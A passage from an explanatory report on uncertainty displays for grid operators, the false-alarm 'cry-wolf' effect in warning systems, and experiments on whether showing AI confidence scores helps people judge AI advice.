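People also take an edge as the line between safe and unsafe places. Padilla's slides attribute this to the way intervals create categories in people's minds. Witt and Clegg (2021) measured the effect in *Dynamic Ensemble Visualizations to Support Understanding for Uncertain Trajectories* by having students decide whether to evacuate a town. Forecasts appeared either as a cone or as 18 moving squares, each following a possible path. With either display, students evacuated about 95% of the towns well inside the cone's area. Beyond the edge, they evacuated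 8% with the cone and 39% with the moving squares, although they were told that the cone contained only 67% of predicted paths.

Witt and Clegg analysed data from only eight students in this experiment, though each made 216 decisions. Witt, Labe and Clegg (2022) again found that perceived risk dropped sharply at the cone's edge and declined more gradually with animated tracks. The moving squares changed how people saw the risk, but the eight-student experiment could not show whether their decisions improved. Evacuating more towns isn't necessarily better, and the students knew that both evacuation and storm damage were costly but not how costly, so there was no correct threshold for evacuating.

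One result does favour the squares. When the forecast became less certain, the possible paths were more spread out, so the risk to towns near the centre fell. Students who saw squares evacuated these towns slightly less often, 93% of the time instead of 98%. With the cone, students evacuated them more often, perhaps because the cone looked bigger.

### When one track crosses the location

People can make the opposite error with sets of tracks. Someone who sees a line running through their town may think the storm is predicted to go there, and may feel safe if the lines pass on either side. The lines are only a sample of possible paths, so a small gap between them is almost no evidence that the storm will miss a town there.

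Padilla and colleagues showed 43 students two oil rigs about 100 km apart and asked which would suffer more damage. The rig closer to the centre of the forecast was always at greater risk. Students wrongly chose the more distant rig in 12 of 688 trials (2%) when a track crossed the closer rig, and in 304 of 688 (44%) when a track crossed the more distant one.

In a repeat of the study, 35 students could also answer that the damage would be equal. When they did choose a rig, they chose the more distant one 238 out of 420 times if it lay on a track, and once out of 481 times if it did not. Moving a single line by a few millimetres reversed many people's judgement of which place was in more danger.

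Design and training may both help. In three later experiments with 303 novices, Padilla's doctoral research found that changes to the display and knowledge about it could both affect such errors. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Hurricane Forecasts with Animated Risk Trajectories* (Witt, Labe and colleagues, 2023) found that the density and arrangement of the moving icons in an animated display influenced how people saw the risk. A designer who draws 10 scenarios instead of 50 may therefore change an operator's impression of the danger without changing the forecast.

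### Bands and lines over time

Grid operators more often see forecasts as graphs with time along the bottom. A fan chart has shaded bands around the forecast, usually darker near the middle and lighter towards the extremes. A spaghetti plot draws each scenario as its own line.

*Designing environmental uncertainty information for experts and non-experts* (Mulder, Lickiss and colleagues, 2020) compared these displays with box plots and a sentence giving the probability. The 138 participants included 79 forecasters and academics, who were classed as experts. For each forecast of ice thickness in a shipping lane 72 hours ahead, participants gave the thinnest and thickest ice they expected. The table shows the average gap between the two.

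| Display | 30% chance of ice over 1 m | 50% chance | 70% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaghetti plot | 1.60 m | 1.89 m | 2.23 m |
| Box plot | 1.48 m | 1.76 m | 2.04 m |
| Fan chart | 1.38 m | 1.68 m | 1.91 m |
| Sentence | 1.18 m | 1.68 m | 1.79 m |

Part of the difference is justified, because the spaghetti plot showed the most extreme scenarios, while the fan and box plots stopped at the 10th and 90th percentiles. But people saw less uncertainty in the fan plot than in the box plot, even though both showed the same percentiles. Experts expected a wider range than non-experts, with an average of 1.84 m compared with 1.57 m.

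Mulder and colleagues also asked people to choose a ship, and found no consistent difference in the quality of choices between displays. That result is weak because of a scoring error. A small ship cost £1,000, plus £8,000 if the ice was thicker than a metre, and a large ship cost £5,000. The two cost the same on average when the chance of thick ice is 50%, but the researchers set the threshold at 56%, so they scored the small ship as the right choice at 50%, where neither ship was better.

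People may also fail to see that a graph shows uncertainty. *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users* (Savelli and Joslyn, 2013) tested temperature forecasts with a range that should contain the outcome 80% of the time. People who saw the range were more decisive and better at identifying unreliable forecasts than those who saw single values. But when the range appeared as a bracket on a graph, some mistook its upper end for the daytime high and its lower end for the nighttime low.

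People can mistake a picture of uncertainty for a picture of some definite quantity, which Joslyn and Savelli call the deterministic construal error. They suspect that it is more common in everyday life than in experiments, because researchers usually tell people beforehand that the graph shows uncertainty. In a control room, an operator could read a band from 1,060 to 1,340 MW as a forecast that wind power will swing between those values. The operator would then prepare for rapid fluctuations, when the real problem might be steady output at an unknown level.

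Most people also assume that values near the middle of a range are the most likely. In an experiment by Tak and colleagues (2015), participants inferred a roughly bell-shaped distribution from every kind of interval graph they saw. The assumption is often reasonable, but it fails when a forecast has two distinct outcomes, as when a storm will either reach a wind farm or miss it.

Graphs may be most useful when time is short. Joslyn and Savelli describe a wildfire experiment by Cheong and colleagues (2016), in which maps and text led to similar decisions when people had time to think. Under time pressure, people decided better with a map whose colours showed how likely each area was to burn. The choice of colours matters because people agree that a darker or more saturated shade means a higher probability, but often disagree on how to rank different colours. In a study of the former US terrorism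 alert scale, 58% of people ranked its colours in an order that conflicted with the official one.

Professionals also need different graphs for different tasks. When Nadav-Greenberg and colleagues (2008) tested weather forecasters, box plots were better for reading exact values, and coloured charts were better for comparing uncertainty across a region.

### Dotplots and animated outcomes

A quantile dotplot lets people estimate a probability by counting dots. A plot with 20 dots divides the forecast into 20 equally likely outcomes and draws each as a dot stacked above its value, so each dot stands for a 5% chance. Matthew Kay and colleagues introduced the design in *When (ish) is My Bus?* (2016) to show bus arrival times on a phone. People estimated probabilities slightly more consistently with dots than with a smooth curve.

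Fernandes and colleagues (2018) tested whether dotplots also improve decisions. They asked people to choose when to go to a bus stop and paid them more for better choices. People who saw a dotplot with 50 dots earned on average 97% of the best possible payoff, about five percentage points more than people who saw only a single arrival time. A cumulative curve, which shows the chance that the bus will have arrived by each minute, worked nearly as well. A sentence giving one probability sometimes worked as well as the graphs, depending on which probability it gave.

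The result is promising for routine choices such as how much reserve to hold but, like the road-salting experiments, provides little evidence about rare emergencies. A 20-dot plot can't show a 1% risk, because each dot represents a 5% chance.

Another design shows possible outcomes one after another, several times a second. Kale and colleagues (2019) found that people recognised trends better with these animations than with static error bars. But an operator has to keep watching to see rare outcomes. Someone who sees ten random frames has about a 35% chance of missing an outcome that occurs in one frame out of ten. Animation may also add little to a good static picture, since Witt and Clegg found similar evacuation rates with moving squares and still lines.

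Operators often have several forecasts of the same quantity, and newer studies test displays of them. In *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems*, Sarma, Hedayati and Kay (2025) examine how pictures of uncertainty affect decisions based on more than one forecast. *Examining Interpretation Strategies for Multiple Forecast Visualizations with Two and Four Forecasts* compares five displays, including bands and animations, when forecasts agree and when they don't.

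### One net-load forecast, drawn three ways

Net load is the demand that remains after subtracting wind and solar power. Suppose an operator has 5,000 MW of other power plants running this evening, and a weather front will cut wind power sometime between 17:00 and 21:00. The grid company has 20 equally likely scenarios, and in each one net load jumps by 700 MW within an hour when the front passes. The jump comes between 17:00 and 18:00 in five scenarios, between 18:00 and 19:00 in another five, and so on until 21:00.

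At 19:00, the front has passed in half of the scenarios. Ten have a net load between 4,100 and 4,300 MW, and ten between 4,800 and 5,050 MW, including three above 5,000 MW. The company could show this forecast in three ways.

| Display | Question it answers well | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|
| 80% band with a middle line | When is the forecast least certain? | Taking the middle line for the likely course of the evening |
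| 20 scenario lines | How fast could net load rise? | Trusting one line, or taking the highest for the worst case |
| Dotplot for 19:00 | How likely is a shortfall at 19:00? | Overlooking what happens before and after |

The band is about 220 MW wide at 17:00 and 870 MW wide at 19:00, so the operator can see when to keep the most flexibility. But its middle line is misleading. At 19:00 the line is at 4,550 MW, and no scenario is within 200 MW of that. It also never rises by more than 300 MW an hour, while every scenario contains a jump of 700 MW. An operator who used the middle line to decide how quickly other plants must respond would plan for less than half the speed required.

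The scenario lines show the jump clearly, but the operator may settle on one line, such as the one that best matches the last hour's wind, and prepare only for that. The highest line also isn't an upper limit. If the real evening behaves like one more scenario, net load at a given hour has a 1-in-21 chance, or about 5%, of being above all 20 lines.

In the dotplot for 19:00, three of the 20 dots are above 5,000 MW, so the operator can count a 15% chance of a shortfall. If starting a reserve plant is worthwhile above a 10% chance, the operator should start it whenever more than two dots are over the limit. The band is less exact. Its upper edge, at 5,020 MW, shows only that the chance of exceeding 5,000 MW is at least 10%. But the dots contain no information about the 700 MW jump, and a dotplot for 17:00 would have no dots above the limit.

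## Do false alarms make operators stop responding?

Operators can study a forecast graph when they have time, but an alarm interrupts other work and calls for a quick decision. In laboratory experiments, people who hear many false alarms respond more slowly and ignore some of the real ones. Evidence from public tornado warnings is disputed. One of the few studies of professionals at work found that air traffic controllers received many false alarms but showed no sign of neglecting real ones.

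### Why most alarms for rare events are false

Suppose a fault occurs in 1 of every 1,000 ten-minute periods. A detector catches 95% of the faults and gives a false alarm in 5% of the fault-free periods. Over 100,000 periods, or about two years, it would produce these results.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Fault (100 periods) | 95 | 5 |
| No fault (99,900 periods) | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Of the 5,090 alarms, 4,995 (98%) are false. This percentage is the false-alarm ratio, the share of alarms that no event follows. The false-alarm rate, the share of uneventful periods in which an alarm sounds, is only 5%. A vendor can therefore accurately advertise a 5% false-alarm rate even when an operator rightly complains that nearly every alarm is false.

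Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, point out that operators learn from experience how often an alarm is true, rather than the detector's technical properties. If h is the share of faults caught, f the false-alarm rate and b how often faults occur, then

share of alarms that are true = h × b / (h × b + f × (1 − b)).

Here, 1.9% of alarms are true. Catching every fault would raise that share only to 2.0%, because quiet periods outnumber faults by 999 to 1. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

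An alarm that is nearly always false can still be useful. When this detector sounds an alarm, the probability of a fault rises from 0.1% to 1.9%. If the fault were the overload in the earlier redispatch example, 1.9% would be far below the 10% threshold for redispatching, but a check that showed for certain whether there was a fault would be worth making if it cost less than about 3,400 euros. However, the operator would have to make about seven such checks a day for this detector alone.

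### Fewer false alarms, more misses

Most detectors calculate a score and sound an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold removes false alarms but also some real ones. If the scores for faulty and normal periods follow normal distributions with equal spread, cutting this detector's false-alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce the share of faults it catches from 95% to about 58%. Even then, 63% of its alarms would be false.

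LeClerc's road-salting experiment, which varied the threshold for a computer's advice, had the same trade-off. The temperature fell below freezing on 18 of the 60 nights.

| Advises salting when the chance of freezing is at least | Nights with advice to salt | False-alarm ratio | Freezing nights missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 |

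Raising the threshold from lowest to highest reduced the false-alarm ratio by only 15 percentage points, and at the highest setting the computer missed most of the freezing nights. Even at the correct threshold of 20%, nearly two-thirds of the advice to salt was a false alarm, which is common when an event costs much more than the precaution.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that US tornado forecasters have also changed their threshold and now require stronger evidence before they warn. They issue fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes and give people less warning, while their skill has stayed the same. To reduce both false alarms and misses, forecasters would need better data or a better model.

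### The dispute over tornado warnings

Psychologists call the loss of response after false alarms the cry-wolf effect. Shlomo Breznitz studied it for his book *Cry Wolf* (1984) by threatening volunteers with an electric shock and then cancelling it. People showed less fear when the threat returned. In some experiments, volunteers received three successive warnings over three minutes and could act to protect themselves during that time. Most of those who did acted as soon as the first warning began. However, less fear does not necessarily mean less protective action, and these were laboratory experiments in which the shock threatened only the volunteer.

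Tornado warnings provide evidence from outside the laboratory, because about three in four US warnings are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12–29% and injuries by 14–32%, with other factors held constant.

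Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed 804 people by telephone within a month of 17 weather events. They asked people what they had done because casualty figures don't record whether the victims heard a warning and ignored it. The odds that someone had taken any protective action were about 18% lower where the county's false-alarm ratio was 10 percentage points higher.

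Yet people seemed hardly to notice the false alarms. About 65% rated their frequency as 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, although the actual false alarm ratio was above 50% in most areas. People's ratings did not predict whether they had acted. False alarms seem unlikely to discourage people who don't think there are many, so something else about these counties may explain the result. It could also easily be a coincidence, because the 804 people lived in only 17 places. Only 11% of the sampled households took part.

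In a large regional survey, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (*False Alarms and Missed Events*, 2015) found that people who thought the warning system made many errors trusted the US weather service less, and that people with less trust were less likely to say they would take shelter. These perceptions partly reflected the system's actual record where people lived. But respondents were reacting to a hypothetical warning, and what people say they would do is weaker evidence than what they did.

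Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed about 4,000 adults in the southeastern United States across four surveys. The actual false alarm ratio in a respondent's county did not predict whether the person had acted on a past warning. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted. About 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38% said they would second-guess future warnings.

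Some of the disagreement comes from poor measurement. Lim and colleagues calculated each county's false-alarm ratio from five years of records, but the average respondent's county had only about 13 warnings. With so few warnings, chance alone can easily move the ratio by 10 percentage points, which makes a real effect harder to detect. Their respondents also had to remember what they had done, whereas Trainor and colleagues asked soon after the event.

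The false-alarm ratio may reflect the place as well as the forecasts. A warning counts as false if nobody can confirm a tornado. In thinly populated areas, people may be less likely to see a tornado, and help may take longer to reach the injured. Such areas could then have both more false alarms and more deaths without anyone ignoring a warning. Simmons and Sutter controlled for several differences between tornadoes, but a statistical model can't account for every difference between places.

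Measurement problems probably don't explain all of the disagreement. In the two main estimates by Lim and colleagues, the odds of acting are 3% and 6% higher when the false alarm ratio is 10 points higher. Neither increase is statistically significant, but the margins of error rule out a decrease as large as the 18% that Trainor and colleagues found. The positive link with perceived false alarms may arise because people who pay close attention to the weather both notice false alarms and take shelter.

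Randomly assigning people to different false-alarm rates avoids the problem of differences between places. The road-salting study, published by LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) as *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had 354 students in its final analysis. Students who received only advice lost an average of $1,084 a night when the computer used the 10% threshold and $1,033 when it used 30%. Their trust, on a six-point scale, was 2.3 at the 10% threshold and 2.7 at 30%. But raising the threshold from the correct 20% to 30% made no significant difference to their decisions, trust or compliance. Keeping the threshold at 20% and adding the probability of freezing to the advice saved $59 a night.

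This suggests that false alarms do reduce response, but that changing their share from about two-thirds to a half makes only a modest difference. The evidence doesn't cover what happens when 98% of alarms are false. Simmons and Sutter calculated that false alarms and warning time had about equal effects on tornado casualties, so forecasters could not save lives simply by trading one kind of error for another. Lim and colleagues advise undecided forecasters to issue the warning.

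Utilities issue public warnings too. One resident of Carnation, a Washington State town below a dam that supplies Seattle with water, told Nautilus that after repeated false sirens she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real.

Operators learn a system's record faster than these residents do. The public gets no official notice that a tornado warning was false, and respondents in the southeastern surveys estimated the false alarm ratio at 39% on average when it was about 88%. An operator may get more alarms in an hour than a resident gets warnings in five years, and usually finds out soon afterwards whether each was real. Operators therefore have more opportunity to lose confidence in an alarm, but also to learn which alarms to trust.

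### How people who monitor equipment respond

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), 138 students worked on a demanding task while alarms sounded. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% tended to answer all or none.

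Matching is a poor strategy when alarms look alike. With the costs from the redispatch example and alarms that are right 25% of the time, acting on every alarm costs 20,000 euros per alarm, while ignoring them all costs 50,000 euros per alarm on average. Acting on a random quarter of them costs an average of 42,500 euros per alarm, because three-quarters of the real overloads still go unanswered.

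Matching would also change which detector threshold is best. The original detector catches 95% of faults, but only 1.9% of its alarms are true. If operators answered 1.9% of its alarms, they would act on fewer than 2% of faults. With the stricter threshold, the detector catches 58% of faults and 37% of its alarms are true, so operators who matched would act on about 21% of faults. This calculation extrapolates the students' behaviour well beyond the conditions tested, but it shows how operators could act on more faults with a detector that misses more of them.

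Manzey and colleagues cite an experiment by Getty and colleagues (1995) in which people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true, but clearly slowed down when only 25% were. Many alarms for rare events are less reliable than that.

When false alarms are common, people ignore fewer alarms if they can check them. Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 participants, in which between 10% and 90% of alarms were true. When half or fewer of the alarms were true and participants could not check them, most left a significant number unanswered. Access to the underlying data greatly reduced this effect, even when checking took more effort. Responses also depended on how many other tasks participants had, so being able to check may help less during an alarm flood.

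False alarms and misses also affect operators differently. Joachim Meyer (2001) distinguished compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is carrying on with other work when it doesn't. ("Over-reliance" uses the word more broadly.) An operator who has seen many false alarms may stop responding to them but still assume all is well when no alarm sounds. After a missed fault, an operator may respond to every alarm but keep checking the gauges in between.

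Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens tested this idea in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (2006). Participants, some of them licensed pilots, flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and watched for system failures. False alarms were associated with worse handling of system failures, while failures the alarm missed were associated with worse performance on the other tasks. This fits Meyer's account, since people who don't trust a silent alarm have to spend attention checking for failures themselves.

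The two effects are partly linked. *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), by Dixon, Wickens and Jason McCarley, reports a later experiment with 32 students. False alarms weakened both compliance and reliance, whereas misses seemed to affect only reliance. False alarms also hurt overall performance more than misses did, possibly because people notice a false alarm at once but may never notice a miss. In a real plant, however, a single missed fault can do more harm than thousands of false alarms.

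In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for a cry-wolf effect among working air traffic controllers. They analysed 495 automatic alerts that two aircraft might come too close, almost half of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true ones, or that these controllers responded later. Controllers had often redirected the aircraft before the alert sounded.

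Air traffic controllers watch the traffic themselves and know how to judge a conflict, so they can judge which alerts are false and ignore those. This makes them a better comparison for grid operators than students who have only the alarm to rely on. But the controllers' alerts were right about half the time, and a grid operator can't see a transformer fault developing the way a controller can see two aircraft converging. Operators are probably most at risk of a cry-wolf effect when an alarm is usually false and they can't check it quickly.

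### Alarms that state their own likelihood

An ordinary alarm gives the same warning whether a score is just above the threshold or far above it. In *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988), Robert Sorkin, Barry Kantowitz and Susan Kantowitz proposed an alarm that also indicates how likely the event is. In their experiment, people did a tracking task while judging whether a set of numbers contained a signal. A simulated monitoring system indicated the likelihood of a signal through colours or synthetic speech. Such alarms could help people divide their attention between the tasks, and did not necessarily add to their mental load.

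With a second alarm level, the fault detector from the earlier example could give a "probable fault" alarm when its score passes the stricter threshold and a "possible fault" alarm when the score passes only the original one.

| Over 100,000 periods | Alarms | Real faults | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | 5,090 | 95 | 1.9% |
| Probable fault | 158 | 58 | 37% |
| Possible fault | 4,932 | 37 | 0.8% |

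The operator can now act on the 158 alarms that are well above a 10% threshold and leave the other 4,932 for a routine check, even though the detector is no better and the total number of alarms is the same. If the two levels appear only as words, the operator also needs to know the percentages, because "probable" here means 37%.

As this arithmetic would suggest, Bustamante and Bliss found in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals* that people with a likelihood alarm responded to fewer alarms overall, but to more of the true ones and fewer of the false ones. The difference was clearest when they had a lot of other work. This is encouraging for control rooms, where operators most need help choosing between alarms when they are busy.

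Not every test has found that extra alert levels help. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information*, Wickens and Angela Colcombe (2007) had student pilots use alerts with different thresholds and numbers of levels. Three-level alerts did no better than two-level ones. Extra levels can help only if they separate real events from false alarms and the operator would respond differently to each level. A utility can check the first condition by recording how often alarms at each level prove true.

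### Limits on alarm rates

Industrial standards mostly limit how many alarms an operator gets, whether or not they are true. The best-known guide is Publication 191 from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), a British industry body. It rates the average number of alarms per operator in steady operation as follows.

| Average alarm rate | EEMUA's rating |
|---|---|
| More than one a minute | Very likely to be unacceptable |
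| One every 2 minutes | Likely to be over-demanding |
| One every 5 minutes | Manageable |
| Less than one every 10 minutes | Very likely to be acceptable |

After a major upset, EEMUA considers up to 10 alarms in the first 10 minutes manageable, and more than 100 so excessive that operators are likely to abandon the alarm system. The American standard ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation, has similar targets. It treats about 150 alarms a day for each operator as acceptable, about 300 as the most that is manageable, and more than 10 in 10 minutes as a flood. The rate of 1,000 an hour mentioned earlier for grid control rooms is about 167 every 10 minutes.

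These figures come from industrial experience and engineering judgement, mainly in oil, gas and chemical plants. They aren't experimentally measured thresholds at which people stop responding. An operator's alarms could also be within the limit and still be nearly all false.

The explosion that injured 26 people at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 shows why the number of alarms matters even when they are genuine. According to the British safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, two operators received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every two to three seconds. Liquid was building up behind a closed valve that the control system showed as open. The alarms were poorly prioritised, and the displays did not help the operators see what was wrong.

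False alarms can also lead a site to disable an alarm for everyone. *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov et al., 2026) gives the example of the Deepwater Horizon, an oil rig that exploded in 2010. Its general safety alarm was off so that false alarms would not wake the crew at night, which may have increased the number of deaths. With the alarm off, a more accurate sensor or a better response from workers would not have helped.

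### AI alerts on an already crowded screen

A detector that checks for a fault every ten minutes and has a 5% false-alarm rate produces about seven false alarms a day. Twenty such detectors, each watching a different transformer or line, would produce 144 a day, or one every ten minutes. That would use up the operator's entire allowance before counting any existing alarms. A utility therefore has to judge a new AI alert by how many alarms it adds to the total, as well as by its accuracy.

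Many AI alerts don't need to be alarms. ISA-18.2 reserves the term for conditions that require a timely response from the operator. "Unusual temperature pattern on transformer 7" doesn't meet that definition if the only sensible response is to ask an engineer to look at it next week. It could go on a maintenance list instead, where a high false-alarm ratio does less harm because nobody has to interrupt other work.

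AI can also reduce operators' workload by grouping or ranking existing alarms, as EPRI's aLLarMa does. But if the software hides low-ranked alarms, some of its mistakes will hide real faults. Operators would see fewer false alarms and might come to assume that no alarm means no fault, while rarely discovering what the software had hidden. A safer design keeps the hidden alarms one click away and has engineers regularly check a sample for real faults.

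For the alerts that remain, the findings on checking suggest putting the main evidence next to the alert, such as the last hour's temperature and the normal range. It may also help to explain a false alarm afterwards, with a note such as "Sensor 3 briefly lost its signal", instead of just removing it from the screen. The note gives operators a better basis for deciding whether to believe the next alert. LeClerc cites research on driver warning systems in which people tolerated false alarms better when they could recognise the cause. Many people interviewed by Trainor and colleagues likewise distinguished reasonable warnings that came to nothing from unjustified ones.

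A utility can estimate how many false alarms operators will face by running the detector silently for a few months before launch and comparing its output with the maintenance log. After launch, the figures to watch, as in the air traffic study, are how many true alerts go unanswered and how long operators take to respond to the rest. The share of all alerts answered is misleading, because good operators should ignore some false ones. If faults are too rare to measure responses reliably, the utility can add simulated ones during training, though operators who expect a test may respond faster than they would on an ordinary night shift.

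## Does showing an AI system's confidence help people judge its advice?

In experiments, showing a confidence score beside a recommendation or a written answer has rarely led to better final decisions, even though a likelihood alarm can help people choose which alarms to answer. The scores often change how much people believe the advice, and sometimes which advice they follow. Nearly all the participants were students or members of the public. *CURE2026*, the overview of a workshop on the subject (Gajcin, Jeromela and colleagues, 2026), still reports no consensus on guidelines for communicating uncertainty.

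### How researchers measure reliance

In a typical experiment, people answer a question alone, see the AI's answer and then give a final answer. The researchers know the right answers and make sure the AI is wrong on some questions. They then compare people who saw a confidence score with people who did not.

The simplest measure is agreement, the share of final answers that match the AI's. It includes answers that people would have given anyway, so in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy preferred the switch percentage, the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the AI's answer. Someone who initially disagrees with the AI on 20 of 100 questions and switches on 15 of them has an agreement of 95% but a switch percentage of 75%.

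Neither measure shows whether the person was right to follow the AI. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, therefore looked separately at right and wrong advice. They measured A, the share of right advice that people accepted, and R, the share of wrong advice that people replaced with the right answer. If the AI is right on a share a of the questions, then

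final accuracy = a × A + (1 − a) × R.

An operator can have high accuracy and a very low R. Suppose an assistant predicts on 100 evenings that a line will hold, and is right on 90 of them. An operator who always follows it is right 90% of the time but catches none of its errors. A second operator accepts 81 of the 90 correct predictions and overrides 6 of the 10 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 87%. At the costs given earlier, 20,000 euros for a redispatch and 200,000 for an overload, the first operator loses 2 million euros and the second loses 1.1 million. The second operator is less accurate but makes better decisions, because a missed overload costs ten times as much as an unnecessary redispatch.

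Higher trust is even weaker evidence that people are judging an AI's advice well. Zhang and colleagues discuss an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to detect deception. People alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. Explanations and accuracy figures made people accept more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong, and their scores rose. When an AI is that much more accurate than its users, even an empty reassurance would improve their accuracy by getting them to accept more of its answers.

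These measures also require a known right answer. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that matching trust to a system's reliability is a sensible aim for well-defined problems, but not when the goals and options are unclear. They imagine a hiker who follows correct advice about which path is shorter and is injured in a storm because that path has no shelter. Grid operators will know by morning whether a line overloaded overnight, but they may never know how they should have prepared the grid for a storm. The experiments provide little evidence about advice on questions like storm preparation.

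### Results from before 2025

Zhang and colleagues gave 72 online workers eight facts about a person, such as age and occupation, and asked them to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They chose a task on which people and the AI would be fairly close in accuracy. People alone were right 65% of the time, and the AI 75%. Some participants also saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people.

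When people saw the AI's confidence score, they switched to its answer more often if the score was above 80%, whereas without the score they switched about equally often whatever the AI's confidence. People who saw the score but not the AI's answer also handed over the question more often when the score was above 80%. Showing the score therefore improved trust calibration, meaning that people's trust varied more with the AI's chance of being right, but it did not improve their final accuracy.

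The likely reason is that people and the AI had difficulty with the same questions. When the AI was confident, people usually agreed with it already. When it was unsure, their own answers were no better than its answers. A low score is a cue for people to use their own judgement, which helps only if that judgement is good in those cases. Zhang and colleagues tried to give people an advantage over the AI by hiding one fact, marital status, from it. This made no significant difference, but the AI was only one percentage point less accurate without that fact, so the advantage was small. An operator who knows that a crew is working near the line, when the AI does not, may have a much larger advantage. With only nine people in each of its eight groups, the experiment could also have missed a moderate improvement.

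A system's track record can also affect people's decisions more than its confidence scores do. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022), 1,224 online workers predicted whether people at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. Some groups saw only AI confidence scores between 50% and 80%, and others saw only scores above 80%. Higher scores made people believe more strongly that the AI's predictions were right, but did not reliably make them switch to those predictions more often. After 20 predictions, participants learned that the AI had got 11 or 19 of them right, depending on the group. In the next 20, this record strongly affected how often they switched, while the confidence score had no detectable effect.

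Because each person saw only high or only low scores, this experiment couldn't show how people use a score that varies widely from case to case. It still gives reason to be wary of short trials. An AI that is right 80% of the time has about a 7% chance of getting at least 19 of 20 predictions right by luck. Operators who start with such a run may take little notice of a low score later.

*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) tested different ways of presenting an AI's confidence score. Fifty people with no medical training judged whether 15 skin images showed cancer, with help from an AI that was right on 12 of them. One group saw no score, and the other three saw it as a raw percentage, a recalibrated percentage or a recalibrated frequency. Only the frequency group changed their answers more often when the AI was more confident.

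People may have responded to the unusual wording, which exaggerated the differences between scores, rather than to the frequency format. For a score of 72%, participants were told that in 100 similar cases the AI would call 72 benign, and that 51 of those 72 would be. The second number comes from multiplying the score by itself, so a score of 60% becomes 36 cases and a score of 90% becomes 81. An AI that is 72% sure a case is benign would actually call all 100 such cases benign and be right in about 72 of them.

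### Marking the doubtful parts of an answer

A written answer can contain several claims, some much more doubtful than others. Earlier work, including the study of hedges by Kim and colleagues, attached one statement of uncertainty to the whole answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether more detail about uncertainty helps. They gave 192 Americans, most of them graduates, eight yes-or-no medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could open the links in each answer or search the web before deciding.

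Everyone saw the same answers, but with different displays of uncertainty. One group saw none and another saw a single percentage. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The last group saw words in darker red where the model had been less confident in choosing them.

| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
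|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 82% | 47% |
| One percentage | 77% | 56% |
| Arguments for and against | 82% | 51% |
| Shaded words | 88% | 58% |

Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often overall, and there was no sign that it did so only when the AI was right. The shading raised trust without improving judgement. Perhaps people felt reassured because most of the words were pale. But a pale word can still be false, because word probabilities partly reflect phrasing. Some participants found the shading useful for deciding what to check, while others called it "visual noise".

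By contrast, people who saw the diagram opened links for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% in the group with no uncertainty display, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. They did not agree with the AI more often, and they were less sure of their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram instead of checking outside sources. Some of the paper's click rates are inconsistent with each other, so the direction of this effect is more believable than its size.

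Replacing outside checks with a diagram would be risky in a control room, because a model that relies on an outdated switching procedure may repeat its errors in every part of the diagram. An operator would need to open the procedure itself to notice them.

The single percentage made people less sure of their own answers but did not significantly change how often they agreed with the AI or checked its answers. None of the displays improved final accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group. The researchers deliberately showed the model's own percentages without calibrating them, so better-calibrated ones might have helped more. The questions were also too hard for many people to answer by searching. One participant who described checking carefully and feeling very confident got only half of them right.

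### Decimals or traffic lights?

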